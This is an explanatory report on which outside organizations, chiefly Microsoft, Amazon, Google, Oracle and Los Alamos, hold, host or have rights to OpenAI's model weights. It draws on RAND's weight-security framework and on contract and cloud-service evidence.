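# Outside organizations that hold or host OpenAI's model weights

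## Model weights and the ways an outside organization can reach them

OpenAI depends on other organizations to run its models. Microsoft has a license to the models and sells access to them on its cloud service, Azure. Google has begun to offer them to some of its cloud customers. Amazon and Oracle supply computing power. Since 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, has run an OpenAI reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before it answers) on a classified supercomputer.

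The kind of access an outside organization has determines what it could do with a model and whether OpenAI could prevent it. People use "access" to mean anything from a contractual right to physical entry to the server room.

### What weights are and where they sit

A model's weights are the numbers that determine what it computes from a given input, and they are the part of the model most worth protecting. In training, the developer starts with more or less random values, adjusts them repeatedly until the model's predictions improve, and then leaves them fixed. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American policy research organization RAND, uses "weights" for everything a model learns in training. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes them as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files".

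Anyone with a model's weights and suitable hardware can run the model without OpenAI's permission or monitoring. They also need to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but RAND considered that harder to keep secret than the weights and thought the weights might reveal it. Someone who obtains the weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. RAND cited reports that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, compared with an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

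A model's weights start as files on disks in a storage system. To run the model, servers read the files, send them over the data center's network and load them into the memory of accelerators, the chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that do the model's arithmetic. The weights stay there for as long as the model is answering requests. A company with many users repeats this on many groups of machines, so a popular model exists in a large number of copies at once. Weights have to be online to be useful, and OpenAI contrasted them with other valuable secrets, such as the keys to a cryptocurrency reserve, which their owner can keep disconnected from the internet.

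A worked example gives a feel for the sizes. Take a model with a trillion parameters (a parameter is a single learned number) and store each in one byte. The files come to a trillion bytes, or one terabyte, which would fit on a consumer hard drive. If each accelerator has 200 gigabytes of memory, the weights fill five of them before leaving any room for the user's text. To find how long a copy takes, convert to bits, at eight per byte:

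1,000,000,000,000 bytes × 8 = 8,000,000,000,000 bits

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000,000 bits per second = 800 seconds

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A 10 gigabit-per-second link, which is ordinary in a data center, can carry that in a little over 13 minutes. Real transfers are slower than a link's rated speed, but even at a quarter of that speed, copying the model takes less than an hour. Two bytes per parameter would double the time and half a byte would halve it. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its leading models, so the trillion is an illustration, but RAND wrote in 2024 that some frontier models already took up a terabyte or more.

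The size of a model's weights protects them from being copied only if someone has deliberately limited how fast data can leave the server. RAND suggested one arrangement in which researchers would work with the weights on a server that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take 2.5 million hours, or about 285 years, to transfer, compared with 13 minutes without such a limit. In a rented data center, the person who configures the equipment and sets that limit may not work for OpenAI.

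### Six kinds of access

A license is a legal right to use OpenAI's models. For example, a carmaker could sign a contract now to build a model into its dashboards from next year, and it would have a license before any file left OpenAI. A contract can also grant rights to the weights themselves. According to OpenAI, Microsoft keeps rights to weights, among other things, under their October 2025 agreement. Even so, a right to the weights does not by itself show that anyone has delivered them.

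Holding means that an outside organization runs a copy of the weights on systems it operates itself. Suppose a data-processing firm runs a model on behalf of a group of hospitals. Its license expired last month and it has not yet shut the service down. It rents the servers from someone else, it leaves their configuration to a contractor, and only hospital staff have accounts that can put questions to the model. This firm holds the weights and has none of the other five kinds of access. (The case is contrived, because a holder would normally have several of them.)

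An outside organization that hosts the weights supplies the building or the machines, and OpenAI runs its own copy there. A pension fund, for example, could do this by owning a data center and leasing out all of it. The fund's staff could not enter the building or log in to the machines.

Administrative access is the power to configure the storage, servers or accounts in which weights are stored. An engineer at the data-processing firm's contractor can change who may open a storage folder while working from another country, though she has never seen the machines or typed a question into the model. Physical access is the ability to touch the machines that store or run the weights. The technician who replaces failed drives in the pension fund's building has physical access but no login.

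The remaining kind of access is query access, which lets someone send a model inputs and read its outputs without reaching its weights. A student using ChatGPT on her phone has only query access.

In practice, these kinds of access tend to come together. A company that owns and maintains a data center will have staff who can physically reach the machines, and a company that holds a copy of the weights can usually configure the servers that store it. But commercial arrangements can separate them, so each case has to be checked. In February 2026, before Microsoft and OpenAI amended their contract in April, Microsoft (2026) stated that Azure would host any "stateless" calls to OpenAI's models arising from OpenAI's work with Amazon. (A stateless call doesn't require the server to remember earlier requests.) Under that rule, a customer could have used an OpenAI model through an Amazon product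 while the model's weights were on Microsoft's machines.

A single installation can also involve several companies. Sacra's *OpenAI diversifies cloud compute partners* describes one in which Crusoe, a data center developer, builds and partly owns the infrastructure, Oracle runs the computers and rents them out, and OpenAI uses them. The host's staff then work for at least two employers, each of which may bring in its own contractors.

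### What encryption covers

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Whether that is enough to protect model weights depends on what is happening to them. Security engineers distinguish three states of data: at rest, when it sits on a disk; in transit, when it crosses a network; and in use, when a processor is working on it. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by the newsletter writer elsiejang1, applies these states to model weights.

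Encryption at rest protects the weights on a stolen or discarded drive, provided the key is stored elsewhere. A technician who took the drive home could not read them. Encryption in transit protects the weights as they move between two machines, so an eavesdropper on the cable would record only unreadable data.

Encrypting the weights in storage and in transit does not protect them once the model starts. To produce an answer, an accelerator multiplies the weights by numbers that represent the user's text, and it ordinarily needs the true values to do that. The server therefore fetches the key and decrypts the files as it loads them into memory. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that weights "must be decrypted and deployed in order to be used". Readable weights then remain in the machine until the model shuts down, and a commercial model may run day and night. A company can therefore truthfully say that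 it encrypts every disk and cable while its weights are readable in the memory of a computer that someone else owns.

A server that starts up unattended has to obtain its decryption key automatically, so encryption at rest protects the weights only as well as the rules about which machines and people may request the key. If the host's administrators can change those rules, encryption at rest does little to stop them from reading the weights. In 2024, both OpenAI and RAND favored confidential computing as the remedy. It uses hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated while in use so that the machine's owner cannot read it.

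### Why insiders and physical access count as separate threats

For a 2024 report, RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 ways someone might get at a model's weights, which they sorted into nine categories. The list goes well beyond the usual picture of an outsider breaking in over the internet. It includes software flaws and stolen passwords, but also has separate categories for unauthorized physical access, supply chains (including vendors with access to a company's information) and human intelligence, which means bribing, pressuring or planting people.

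These routes are worth separating because a defense against one does nothing to block another. A well-configured firewall does not stop a person standing beside the server, and an employee with a working login can get past a guarded door. RAND warned that spending more on defenses against malicious software does not make up for gaps in physical security or in the handling of staff.

The paper held that in most cases a person with physical access to a system can eventually get meaningful access to the information on it, and that encryption alone will not prevent this because the information is decrypted when a legitimate user works with it. Insiders are a problem because they already have permission, and most security is designed to stop people who don't.

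RAND defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker a system could probably withstand. Level 2, meant for professional but opportunistic hackers, doesn't cover insiders, even though RAND called them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Level 3 does cover them. It requires the developer to screen employees with access every six months and to limit the number of people who can copy the weights to 20. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy.

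RAND considered a standard cloud provider's guards and locked doors good enough for level 2. For level 3, it wanted machines that the developer did not share with other customers, and physical security run by the developer or a high-end specialist firm rather than the building's owner. Level 4 is meant to withstand most operations by capable intelligence agencies, and RAND suspected that standard cloud service could not provide the necessary isolation, though a more tailored service might.

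The RAND report is less clear about outside organizations holding the weights. Level 3 bars all third-party services from accessing them, yet the report also lists "on-premises deployment", in which a separate organization runs the model independently, among the five settings where weights need protecting. The most natural reading is that an outside holder would have to meet the same standard as the developer, as level 3 also requires of any supplier whose staff could reach sensitive material.

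The levels rest on expert judgment, and nobody has a count of attempted weight thefts to check them against. The experts largely agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. They disagreed widely about how feasible the physical and human routes were, and about how many people could safely have access. Some insisted on the low tens, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. The interviews therefore support treating insiders and physical access as separate problems, but are much less helpful for estimating how likely either is at a particular company.

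The work also dates from mid-2024, when models were far weaker than today's, but RAND still uses its framework. In RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) keep the five levels for weights and add a parallel set for the know-how behind AI systems, which they consider harder to contain because a company can gather weights in a few secured places. Each copy that an outside organization holds reduces that advantage. They also write that access to weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them, so a holder may learn something about OpenAI's methods as well.

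### Five organizations compared

The evidence is stronger for some organizations than for others. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) states that OpenAI built its research systems on Microsoft's Azure cloud and that access to the stored weights of research models goes through Azure's identity checks. The paper therefore documents that Microsoft hosted these weights, at least as of June 2024. It also suggests that Microsoft has some administrative power, since Microsoft runs the identity service. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models under its own name, which suggests that it holds weights as well as hosting them.

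Google's arrangement is newer. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its models would join Google Cloud's catalog, backed by Google's infrastructure. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI*, reports that the service began as a private preview for selected businesses, and that Google Cloud processes the requests when developers connect Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This strongly suggests that Google runs a copy of the models itself, but that is an inference.

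Data Center Frontier's *OpenAI and the Rise of the Multi-Cloud AI Factory* (2026) describes a partnership with Amazon to support both training and running models. Sacra, a market research firm, gives a secondhand account of Oracle that covers who rents computers to whom but not who can log in to them.

In the table, "documented" means that one of the parties or a published account states the point. "Inferred" means that the point follows with reasonable confidence from such a statement, and "unknown" means that the statements described above don't settle it. Physical access is inferred in every case, because whoever runs a data center has to send people in to maintain it. Query access is the least informative row, because anyone can buy it.

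| Kind of access | Microsoft | Amazon | Google | Oracle | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Documented | Unknown | Inferred | Unknown | Inferred |
| Holding | Inferred | Unknown | Inferred | Unknown | Documented |
| Hosting | Documented | Documented | Unknown | Documented | Unknown |
| Administrative access | Inferred | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred |
| Physical access | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |
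| Query access | Documented | Inferred | Documented | Inferred | Inferred |

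## What Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models covers

Microsoft has older and broader rights to OpenAI's technology than any other outside organization. The two companies have revised the contract behind these rights several times and never published it in full, so outsiders have to rely on short announcements, a redacted British competition decision, and the record of a lawsuit. The outline of the license is consistent across these sources, but it is unclear from them how the license treats models that OpenAI never releases, or whether OpenAI has ever given Microsoft the weight files.

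### The exclusive license of 2019 to 2023

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI's new for-profit subsidiary and signed a joint development agreement with it. OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk later sued both companies over OpenAI's turn to profit, and the judge's January 2026 order describes the agreement in its account of the undisputed facts (FindLaw, *Musk v. Altman*). According to the order, Microsoft agreed to build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models and became OpenAI's only cloud supplier. In exchange, it received an exclusive license to commercialize one OpenAI model for one year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source.

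Microsoft's license was narrow at first. In 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive license to GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, and may have used its right to license one model to do so. GeekWire lists the GPT-3 license among the milestones that Microsoft's lawyer raised at trial. The companies widened the terms when Microsoft invested another $2 billion in March 2021, and again when it invested $10 billion in January 2023. The judge's order gives little detail on either revision beyond the fact that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property grew.

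The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent 15 months examining whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI, and decided in March 2025 that it had not. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes a license that covers OpenAI's IP in general, with some exceptions, rather than a single model as before. The license was "exclusive" in that no third company could have the same one, but OpenAI kept identical rights and could go on selling its own models. The 2023 agreement had a term of about eight years, ending in 2030.

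The largest exception was artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that matches people across most intellectual work. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, reported that Microsoft would have lost access to future models if OpenAI's board had declared AGI.

### What Nadella said Microsoft would keep

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and within days hundreds of employees were threatening to leave. Customers who had bought Microsoft products built on OpenAI's models had reason to worry. On the day of the firing, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote in a post that Microsoft had "full access to everything we need" under a long-term agreement.

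Nadella told *New York* magazine that month that customers need not worry if OpenAI disappeared the next day, because "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation." According to Business Insider, he added that Microsoft had the talent, computing power and data to keep serving the product and to do alone what the two companies had been doing together.

Nadella spoke of rights, but Microsoft would also have needed the weights themselves and the code that runs them to keep GPT-4 running if OpenAI had collapsed. Microsoft may already have had its own copy, or the contract may have let it take over the copies that OpenAI kept on Microsoft's Azure servers. Nadella's statement is consistent with either arrangement, but hard to reconcile with a license that gave Microsoft no way to obtain the weights.

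Nadella's statement should be read with some caution, because he was calming customers in the middle of a crisis. Microsoft's actions that weekend suggest it did not think its rights were enough. It set up a new subsidiary to take in Altman and his colleagues, and GeekWire reports that Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had put the cost of absorbing the OpenAI team at roughly $25 billion. The weights would have kept existing products running, but Microsoft wanted the team for the next model.

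### The October 2025 agreement, clause by clause

The companies rewrote the contract again when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft had a strong bargaining position because OpenAI could not restructure without its approval, and according to GeekWire a large investment led by SoftBank depended on the restructuring. The new contract, which OpenAI (2025) announced on October 28, divides Microsoft's IP rights into groups that expire at different times.

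Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032. They now extend to models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", so OpenAI can no longer end Microsoft's access by declaring AGI. An independent panel of experts also has to verify any declaration.

Microsoft's rights to research IP are shorter, lasting through 2030 or until the panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first. OpenAI defined research IP as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". The 2023 agreement was also due to end in 2030, so the companies seem to have kept the research term roughly the same and added about two years for everything else.

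OpenAI gave models "intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example of research IP. Its next sentence begins "Beyond that" and excludes several things from the category: model architecture, model weights, inference code (the software that runs a trained model), finetuning code (the software for training it further) and IP about data center hardware and software. Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights", which implies that it had them before October 2025. OpenAI gave no separate end date for them, but weights and architecture are parts of a model, so the natural guess is 2032.

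"Research IP does not include model weights" takes weights out of the category with the earlier end date. A casual reader could easily mistake this for a restriction on Microsoft.

Under another clause, if Microsoft uses OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before anyone has declared AGI, the resulting models are subject to limits on computing power. OpenAI described these limits as far above what developers then used to train leading models. The clause would be pointless if the license only let Microsoft resell OpenAI's products, so Microsoft can evidently use OpenAI's IP to build its own models.

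### Two readings for internal-only models

OpenAI defined research IP to include models it trains for its own researchers and never sells, but to exclude model weights. This wording leaves it unclear whether the weights of those internal-only models count as research IP.

Under one possible reading, the whole-model reading, an internal-only model is research IP as a whole, including its weights. The phrase "Beyond that" supports this reading because it suggests that the list of exclusions applies to everything except the internal models OpenAI had just mentioned. Microsoft would then have rights to the weights until 2030 at the latest, or until the panel verified AGI, if that happened sooner.

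The alternative reading is that weights are never research IP, whatever OpenAI built the model for. The research category would then cover only the know-how behind an internal model, such as its training recipe. The definition supports this reading, since a file of numbers is not a method. Microsoft's rights to the weights would presumably last through 2032, even if AGI is achieved before then.

The whole-model reading looks stronger. A model consists of very little besides its architecture, its weights, and the code for running and finetuning it, so on the weights-apart reading, OpenAI would have had almost no reason to mention internal models. But this inference depends on the exact wording of a blog post, and the contract presumably has definitions that settle the question.

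Under either reading, Microsoft had some right to the weights of unreleased models as of October 2025. The readings differ on how long that right lasts and what can end it.

Which term applies to a model also depends on the word "intended". Suppose OpenAI trains a model to help its own engineers find bugs, then decides six months later to sell it. On the whole-model reading, that decision would move the weights from the shorter term to the longer one. A model that OpenAI always meant to sell would never have been research IP, even while only its staff could use it. OpenAI did not explain who decides what a model is for, or whether Microsoft can challenge the decision.

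### What changed in 2026

In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the October terms still held. The statement said Microsoft keeps its "exclusive license and access to intellectual property across OpenAI models and products". "Access" goes a little further than "rights", the word in the October announcement, but a company that could only send questions to a model might also use it.

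The bigger change came on April 27, when OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft published the same text. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's IP "for models and products" through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they still ship first on Azure unless Microsoft does not support what they need. The end of exclusivity matters for the security of the weights mainly because OpenAI can now give other companies similar licenses.

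The words "research", "weights", "safety" and "AGI" do not appear in the April announcement. A contract amendment usually leaves unmentioned terms in place, which would mean that Microsoft's research rights continue until 2030. But the April text is a five-bullet summary, and "models and products" was the October name for the group of rights that excluded research. OpenAI and Microsoft may have dropped the research rights, or they may have thought them too minor for the announcement. In February they said that their IP relationship was unchanged, but they did not repeat that assurance in April.

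It is also unclear whether the AGI provisions survive. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* reported that the amendment removes the AGI clause entirely. The article is a weak source on this point, because it also says that Microsoft would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, whereas under the October terms OpenAI would make the declaration and the expert panel would check it. The announcement itself supports only the narrower claim that AGI no longer affects OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, which now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". If the companies did drop AGI from the whole contract, the research rights (assuming they survive) would simply run to 2030.

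OpenAI never explained the "safety guardrails". They could have been limits on what Microsoft may do with a post-AGI model, security standards for storing its weights, or a veto for OpenAI over certain uses. They were the only safety condition that the October announcement attached to Microsoft's license, and they applied only to models built after AGI. If AGI is no longer an event under the contract, nothing marks when the guardrails would begin. They may still exist in some form, but neither company mentioned them in April.

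### A test case from July 2026

A July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers, involved an unreleased OpenAI research model. Did Microsoft have a right to that model's weights at the time?

If OpenAI intended a model for research only and the panel had not verified AGI, whether Microsoft's license covers that model depends on how one reads the October wording and on what happened to the research rights in April.

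| Reading of the October text | If research rights survived April | If research rights ended in April |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-model | Yes, through 2030 at the latest | No |
| Weights-apart | Yes, probably through 2032 | Yes, probably through 2032 |

Microsoft has a right to the weights in three of the four cases. The exception combines the stronger reading of the October text with the less likely account of April, so it is somewhat plausible, but Microsoft probably did have a legal claim. The claim is firmer if OpenAI was testing a model that it planned to sell, because that model would fall under "models and products" regardless of how the other questions are answered.

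The published terms do not include a delivery schedule, so OpenAI may not have had to send Microsoft each experimental version as it came out of training. Microsoft probably had a right to the July model under those terms, but they do not establish who had the files.

### Evidence that OpenAI delivered weights or code

Strong evidence that OpenAI delivered model weights to Microsoft would be a document or sworn statement that it gave Microsoft particular files. Moderate evidence would be hard to explain unless Microsoft had a copy or a firm right to demand one. Weak evidence would be consistent with Microsoft having only a license. None of the evidence from the trial, the regulators or the companies' filings is strong.

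The most suggestive evidence is a sentence in the British decision, where the CMA wrote that Microsoft benefits from "disclosure obligations". Among other things, these require OpenAI to disclose something that the CMA removed from the published version for commercial confidentiality. So OpenAI had a contractual duty, at least as of early 2025, to hand over some kind of information. The missing words could be "model weights", but they could as easily be "research results" or "planned releases". The sentence is moderate evidence that OpenAI has to deliver something, and weak evidence that it has to deliver weights.

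The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also obtained the contracts by ordering three cloud companies and two AI developers to turn over their partnership agreements. It published a study in January 2025, but combined or anonymized its findings to protect trade secrets, so the study shows little about what any one company received.

Nadella testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that Microsoft's investments had brought it OpenAI's "know-how" as well as the license, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026). Microsoft had also won the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and in future it may place one for every ten people OpenAI employs. Waters (2026), in *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI*, reports that Nadella described Microsoft as having broad access to the technology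 but not operational control.

The testimony is moderate evidence that OpenAI's methods reach Microsoft, but weak evidence that the weights do, because people and documents can carry know-how without them. The embedding right raises a separate problem, since Microsoft employees who work inside OpenAI are the kind of insiders RAND worried about. They might be able to access the weights of unreleased models without OpenAI delivering anything to Microsoft. Piedmont Exedra does not report how many people Microsoft has placed there or what they can access.

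The court exhibits GeekWire describes deal with money, computing power, vetoes and the firing of Altman, and its account doesn't mention a transfer of weights. The judge's summary of the undisputed facts covers supercomputers and licenses but doesn't mention a transfer either. These omissions are weak evidence that no transfer took place, because Musk's lawyers chose the exhibits to show that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission and did not need to prove which files Microsoft had.

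The verdict in Musk's lawsuit did not settle what Microsoft received either. According to Dechert (2026), the law firm that defended Microsoft, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge then dismissed all his claims, including the one against Microsoft. The court therefore had no reason to rule on the question.

Securities filings have so far revealed nothing about whether OpenAI delivered its model weights to Microsoft, though they are a promising place to look because companies can face penalties for misleading investors. In its *Form 10-K* (2026), for the year to June 2026, Microsoft says it believes that its research and product development do not materially depend on any single license. Taken literally, that would be a striking thing to say about its OpenAI license. But it is also the kind of general sentence that companies repeat from year to year, and it would be equally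 true if Microsoft had its own copies of the weights or if it had good alternatives to OpenAI's models.

In a document for investors from early 2026, OpenAI warned that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership, according to The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports*. The warning doesn't show where the weights are. OpenAI's IPO filings may be a better source. The company submitted a confidential draft prospectus to the US securities regulator around May 22, 2026, according to Bihani's *OpenAI Confidentially Files For IPO*. American companies that go public normally have to file their most important contracts with the prospectus, although they can black out sensitive terms. The Microsoft agreement would be an obvious candidate.

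On an earnings call two days after the April amendment, Nadella told investors that Microsoft still had access to OpenAI's frontier models through 2032 and planned to "fully exploit it", according to eWeek's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New OpenAI Deal*. On the same call, Microsoft described itself as "innovating on OpenAI IP" to improve its products and lower the cost of providing them. One of its examples was Researcher, a feature of its Copilot assistant that answers faster by adjusting how much it reasons to the difficulty of the request.

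Engineers with access to a model's weights can make it cheaper and faster in many ways, such as storing the weights in fewer bits or training a smaller model to imitate it. They can also get some of the same gains without the weights, by sending easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. Microsoft could have used either approach in the Researcher example, though the phrase "innovating on OpenAI IP" suggests its engineers worked with the weights. The earnings call shows that they adapted OpenAI's technology, but it is only weak to moderate evidence that they had access to the weights.

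Microsoft's sale of OpenAI's models from Azure is still the best evidence that OpenAI delivers models to Microsoft. It is moderate evidence that Microsoft has its own copies of the models it sells, and it fits what Nadella claimed in 2023. It is not evidence about models that OpenAI keeps for its own researchers, because Microsoft does not sell those. The case that OpenAI delivers them too rests on a disputed definition and a sentence with the key words removed.

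## Copies that cloud companies run to sell OpenAI's models

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell OpenAI's models to their cloud customers. The April 2026 amendment to Microsoft's contract, which Foley (2026) describes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, allowed Amazon and Google to do so. Amazon announced its plans a day later. Google followed in October, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026).

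A cloud company can sell a model by running a copy on its own servers, which requires the weights. It can also sell the model without having the weights, by passing each request on to servers that OpenAI runs. Customers may not notice the difference, because they log in and pay the same way in both cases. Finding out who has the weights requires looking at how each service works.

OpenAI has published the weights of some of its models. Google Cloud's *OpenAI models* covers two of these "open-weight" models, gpt-oss 120B and gpt-oss 20B. Google's customers can use a copy that Google manages or set up their own. AWS's *OpenAI* shows that Amazon offers both models, along with two open-weight models for content moderation. OpenAI released the gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone download, change and resell them. An "OpenAI" listing in a cloud catalog therefore doesn't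 show that the cloud company holds private weights. The rest of this section covers the closed models, whose weights OpenAI keeps private.

### A request to Azure

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Foundry, Azure's service for building with AI models, and calls them "Azure Direct Models". Suppose an insurance company uses one to summarize claims. Its software sends the text of a claim to Azure, where filters check it for harmful content. The model then writes a summary, which the filters also check before Azure sends it back.

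Microsoft states in its privacy documentation that it hosts the models in its own Azure environment and that they "do NOT interact with any services operated by" their developers, such as ChatGPT or OpenAI's API (the service through which programmers use OpenAI's models directly). OpenAI does not receive the insurer's claims or the summaries.

Microsoft also monitors the models for abuse. Its software looks for signs of misuse and may select a sample of a customer's prompts and answers for review. An AI model normally does the review, and if people are needed too, they are Microsoft employees. OpenAI has no role in this monitoring, though it would have good reason to want one.

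In a separate post on the security of AI models, Microsoft wrote that it hosts the Azure OpenAI service entirely on its own servers, "with no runtime connections to the model providers". The weights must therefore be on those servers too, so what Microsoft calls hosting amounts to holding the weights. OpenAI cannot be operating the model remotely, because the servers have no connection to OpenAI while the model is running.

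Microsoft's systems fine-tune OpenAI's models as well as run them, which also suggests that Microsoft hosts the weights. Foundry lets customers adapt some models by uploading examples of the answers they want. The training software then has to calculate how small changes to the weights would alter the model's output, which it can only do with the weights loaded.

Microsoft must also keep a good number of copies, because each place where Azure runs a model needs the weights. A customer who picks a "Global" deployment lets Azure process its prompts in any geography where Microsoft has deployed the model, while a "DataZone" deployment keeps processing within a zone such as the United States or the European Union.

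Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in Foundry itself, but Claude, the model family of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, is handled differently. According to an answer on a Microsoft support forum, Anthropic operates the Claude models in Foundry, they are not Azure Direct Models, and the processing takes place on infrastructure that Anthropic manages. A forum answer is not a contract, but this one is consistent with the privacy documentation.

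Microsoft therefore very likely holds the weights of the OpenAI models it sells, which now include GPT-6 Astra. It is less clear how Microsoft gets the files. OpenAI's engineers may help install each new model, perhaps with temporary Azure accounts, and the phrase "no runtime connections" would not rule that out.

### Azure's government and air-gapped clouds

Microsoft runs separate versions of Azure for the US government. One of them, Azure Government, handles sensitive but unclassified work in its own data centers, and Microsoft allows only screened US persons to access its systems. In August 2024, Microsoft's OpenAI service on Azure Government received approval under FedRAMP High, the strictest federal standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data.

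Microsoft's clouds for classified work are "air-gapped", meaning they have no connection to the public internet. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had installed GPT-4 in one of these clouds for US intelligence agencies after 18 months of work. Microsoft described the model as static, so it could read an agency's files but not learn from them. By 2025, Microsoft had approval to offer the service at every US classification level.

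Short of a delivery record, the air-gapped copy is about the strongest evidence that an outside organization holds the weights. OpenAI cannot answer requests from a network it cannot reach, so somebody must have carried the weights (or an encrypted version and its key) into it. OpenAI cannot monitor how people use such a copy or switch it off remotely. If OpenAI finds a flaw in the model, somebody has to carry in the corrected version.

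It is harder to know whose employees can access these copies. Microsoft builds and maintains the classified clouds with cleared staff, but the government decides who gets a clearance and helps decide who enters the buildings. Microsoft and the government may split administrative and physical access in ways that neither would want to publish.

### Amazon Bedrock

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells AI models through its Bedrock service. By June 2026, AWS executive Swami Sivasubramanian was describing GPT-5.5 as "available natively on Amazon Bedrock", according to InfoQ (2026). The more capable GPT-6 Astra became generally available there on September 8.

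OpenAI's guide for developers mostly settles who runs these models. OpenAI writes that Bedrock provides them "through AWS-managed infrastructure" and that AWS controls account access, regional availability and billing. In an earlier version, OpenAI wrote that Bedrock "runs" the models on that infrastructure. The guide is better evidence than an Amazon advertisement would be, because OpenAI has no obvious reason to overstate how much control it gives up.

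The gaps in Bedrock's features also suggest that Amazon is not just forwarding requests to OpenAI. As of July 2026, OpenAI's guide listed several functions that its own API supported but Bedrock did not, including image generation and searching stored files. A service that forwarded everything could have offered these fairly easily. According to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), Bedrock's own inference engine serves Astra. Amazon therefore probably received details of the model's architecture along with the weights, unless OpenAI supplied that part of the software in sealed form.

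Under the February 2026 terms, Azure would have handled stateless requests made through Amazon. Since the April amendment, Amazon has processed them itself. Amazon says Bedrock's managed agents, which use OpenAI's models for longer tasks, also run with "all model inference on Amazon Bedrock".

OpenAI's staff probably cannot log in to the place where Amazon keeps the weights. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* says that Bedrock has a separate deployment account for each company whose models it offers, and that those companies cannot access the accounts. (A cloud account is a walled-off set of storage and servers with its own logins.) This description covers Bedrock in general and doesn't mention OpenAI, so OpenAI may have a special arrangement.

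It is harder to tell whether Amazon's own staff can reach the weights. Bedrock's newer inference engine, Mantle, has a feature that AWS calls "zero operator access". According to OpenAI's guide, this means that AWS operators have "no technical mechanism" to sign in to Mantle's underlying computers or to access customer data, including prompts and answers. AWS presents the design as protection for customers' data, which does not include the weights. But it also protects the weights to some extent, because an engineer who cannot sign in to a server cannot copy the weights from its memory that way.

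That protection has limits. Someone has to put the weights in storage before Mantle loads them, and someone has to write and install Mantle's software. A malicious change to that software could send data out without anyone signing in. The earlier version of OpenAI's guide listed two ways to reach the models on Bedrock, one through Mantle and one through an older route, and the "zero operator access" promise applies to Mantle. Even the protection for customer data has an exception. If AWS detects apparent child sexual abuse material in an image, it may move the material out of the protected environment for review.

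InfoQ also lists encryption at rest and audit logging among Bedrock's security features. Customers use these to manage their own data and review their own accounts' activity. For example, a log of an insurer's requests to GPT-5.5 would not show whether an Amazon engineer had opened the files containing the model's weights.

### Google Cloud

Google's version is the newest and the least documented. Its private preview began on October 21, 2026, and covers GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI expected general availability within weeks, but Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* listed no such launch as of November 23.

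Google said that the models run on dedicated Google Cloud infrastructure behind isolated gateways, according to *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026), an article from the small technology site Digital Matters. "Dedicated" probably means that Google has set machines aside for these models. The article notes that neither Google nor OpenAI has said who operates the serving systems day to day.

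A model's listing in Google Cloud's catalog also doesn't show who runs it. Morange's *What Google Cloud announced in AI this month* lists two ways to use Claude there, one managed by Google and one managed by Anthropic. With the Anthropic-managed version, customers log in with Google credentials and pay through their Google bill, but Anthropic runs the service and processes their data. Morange does not label OpenAI's models as managed by either Google or OpenAI.

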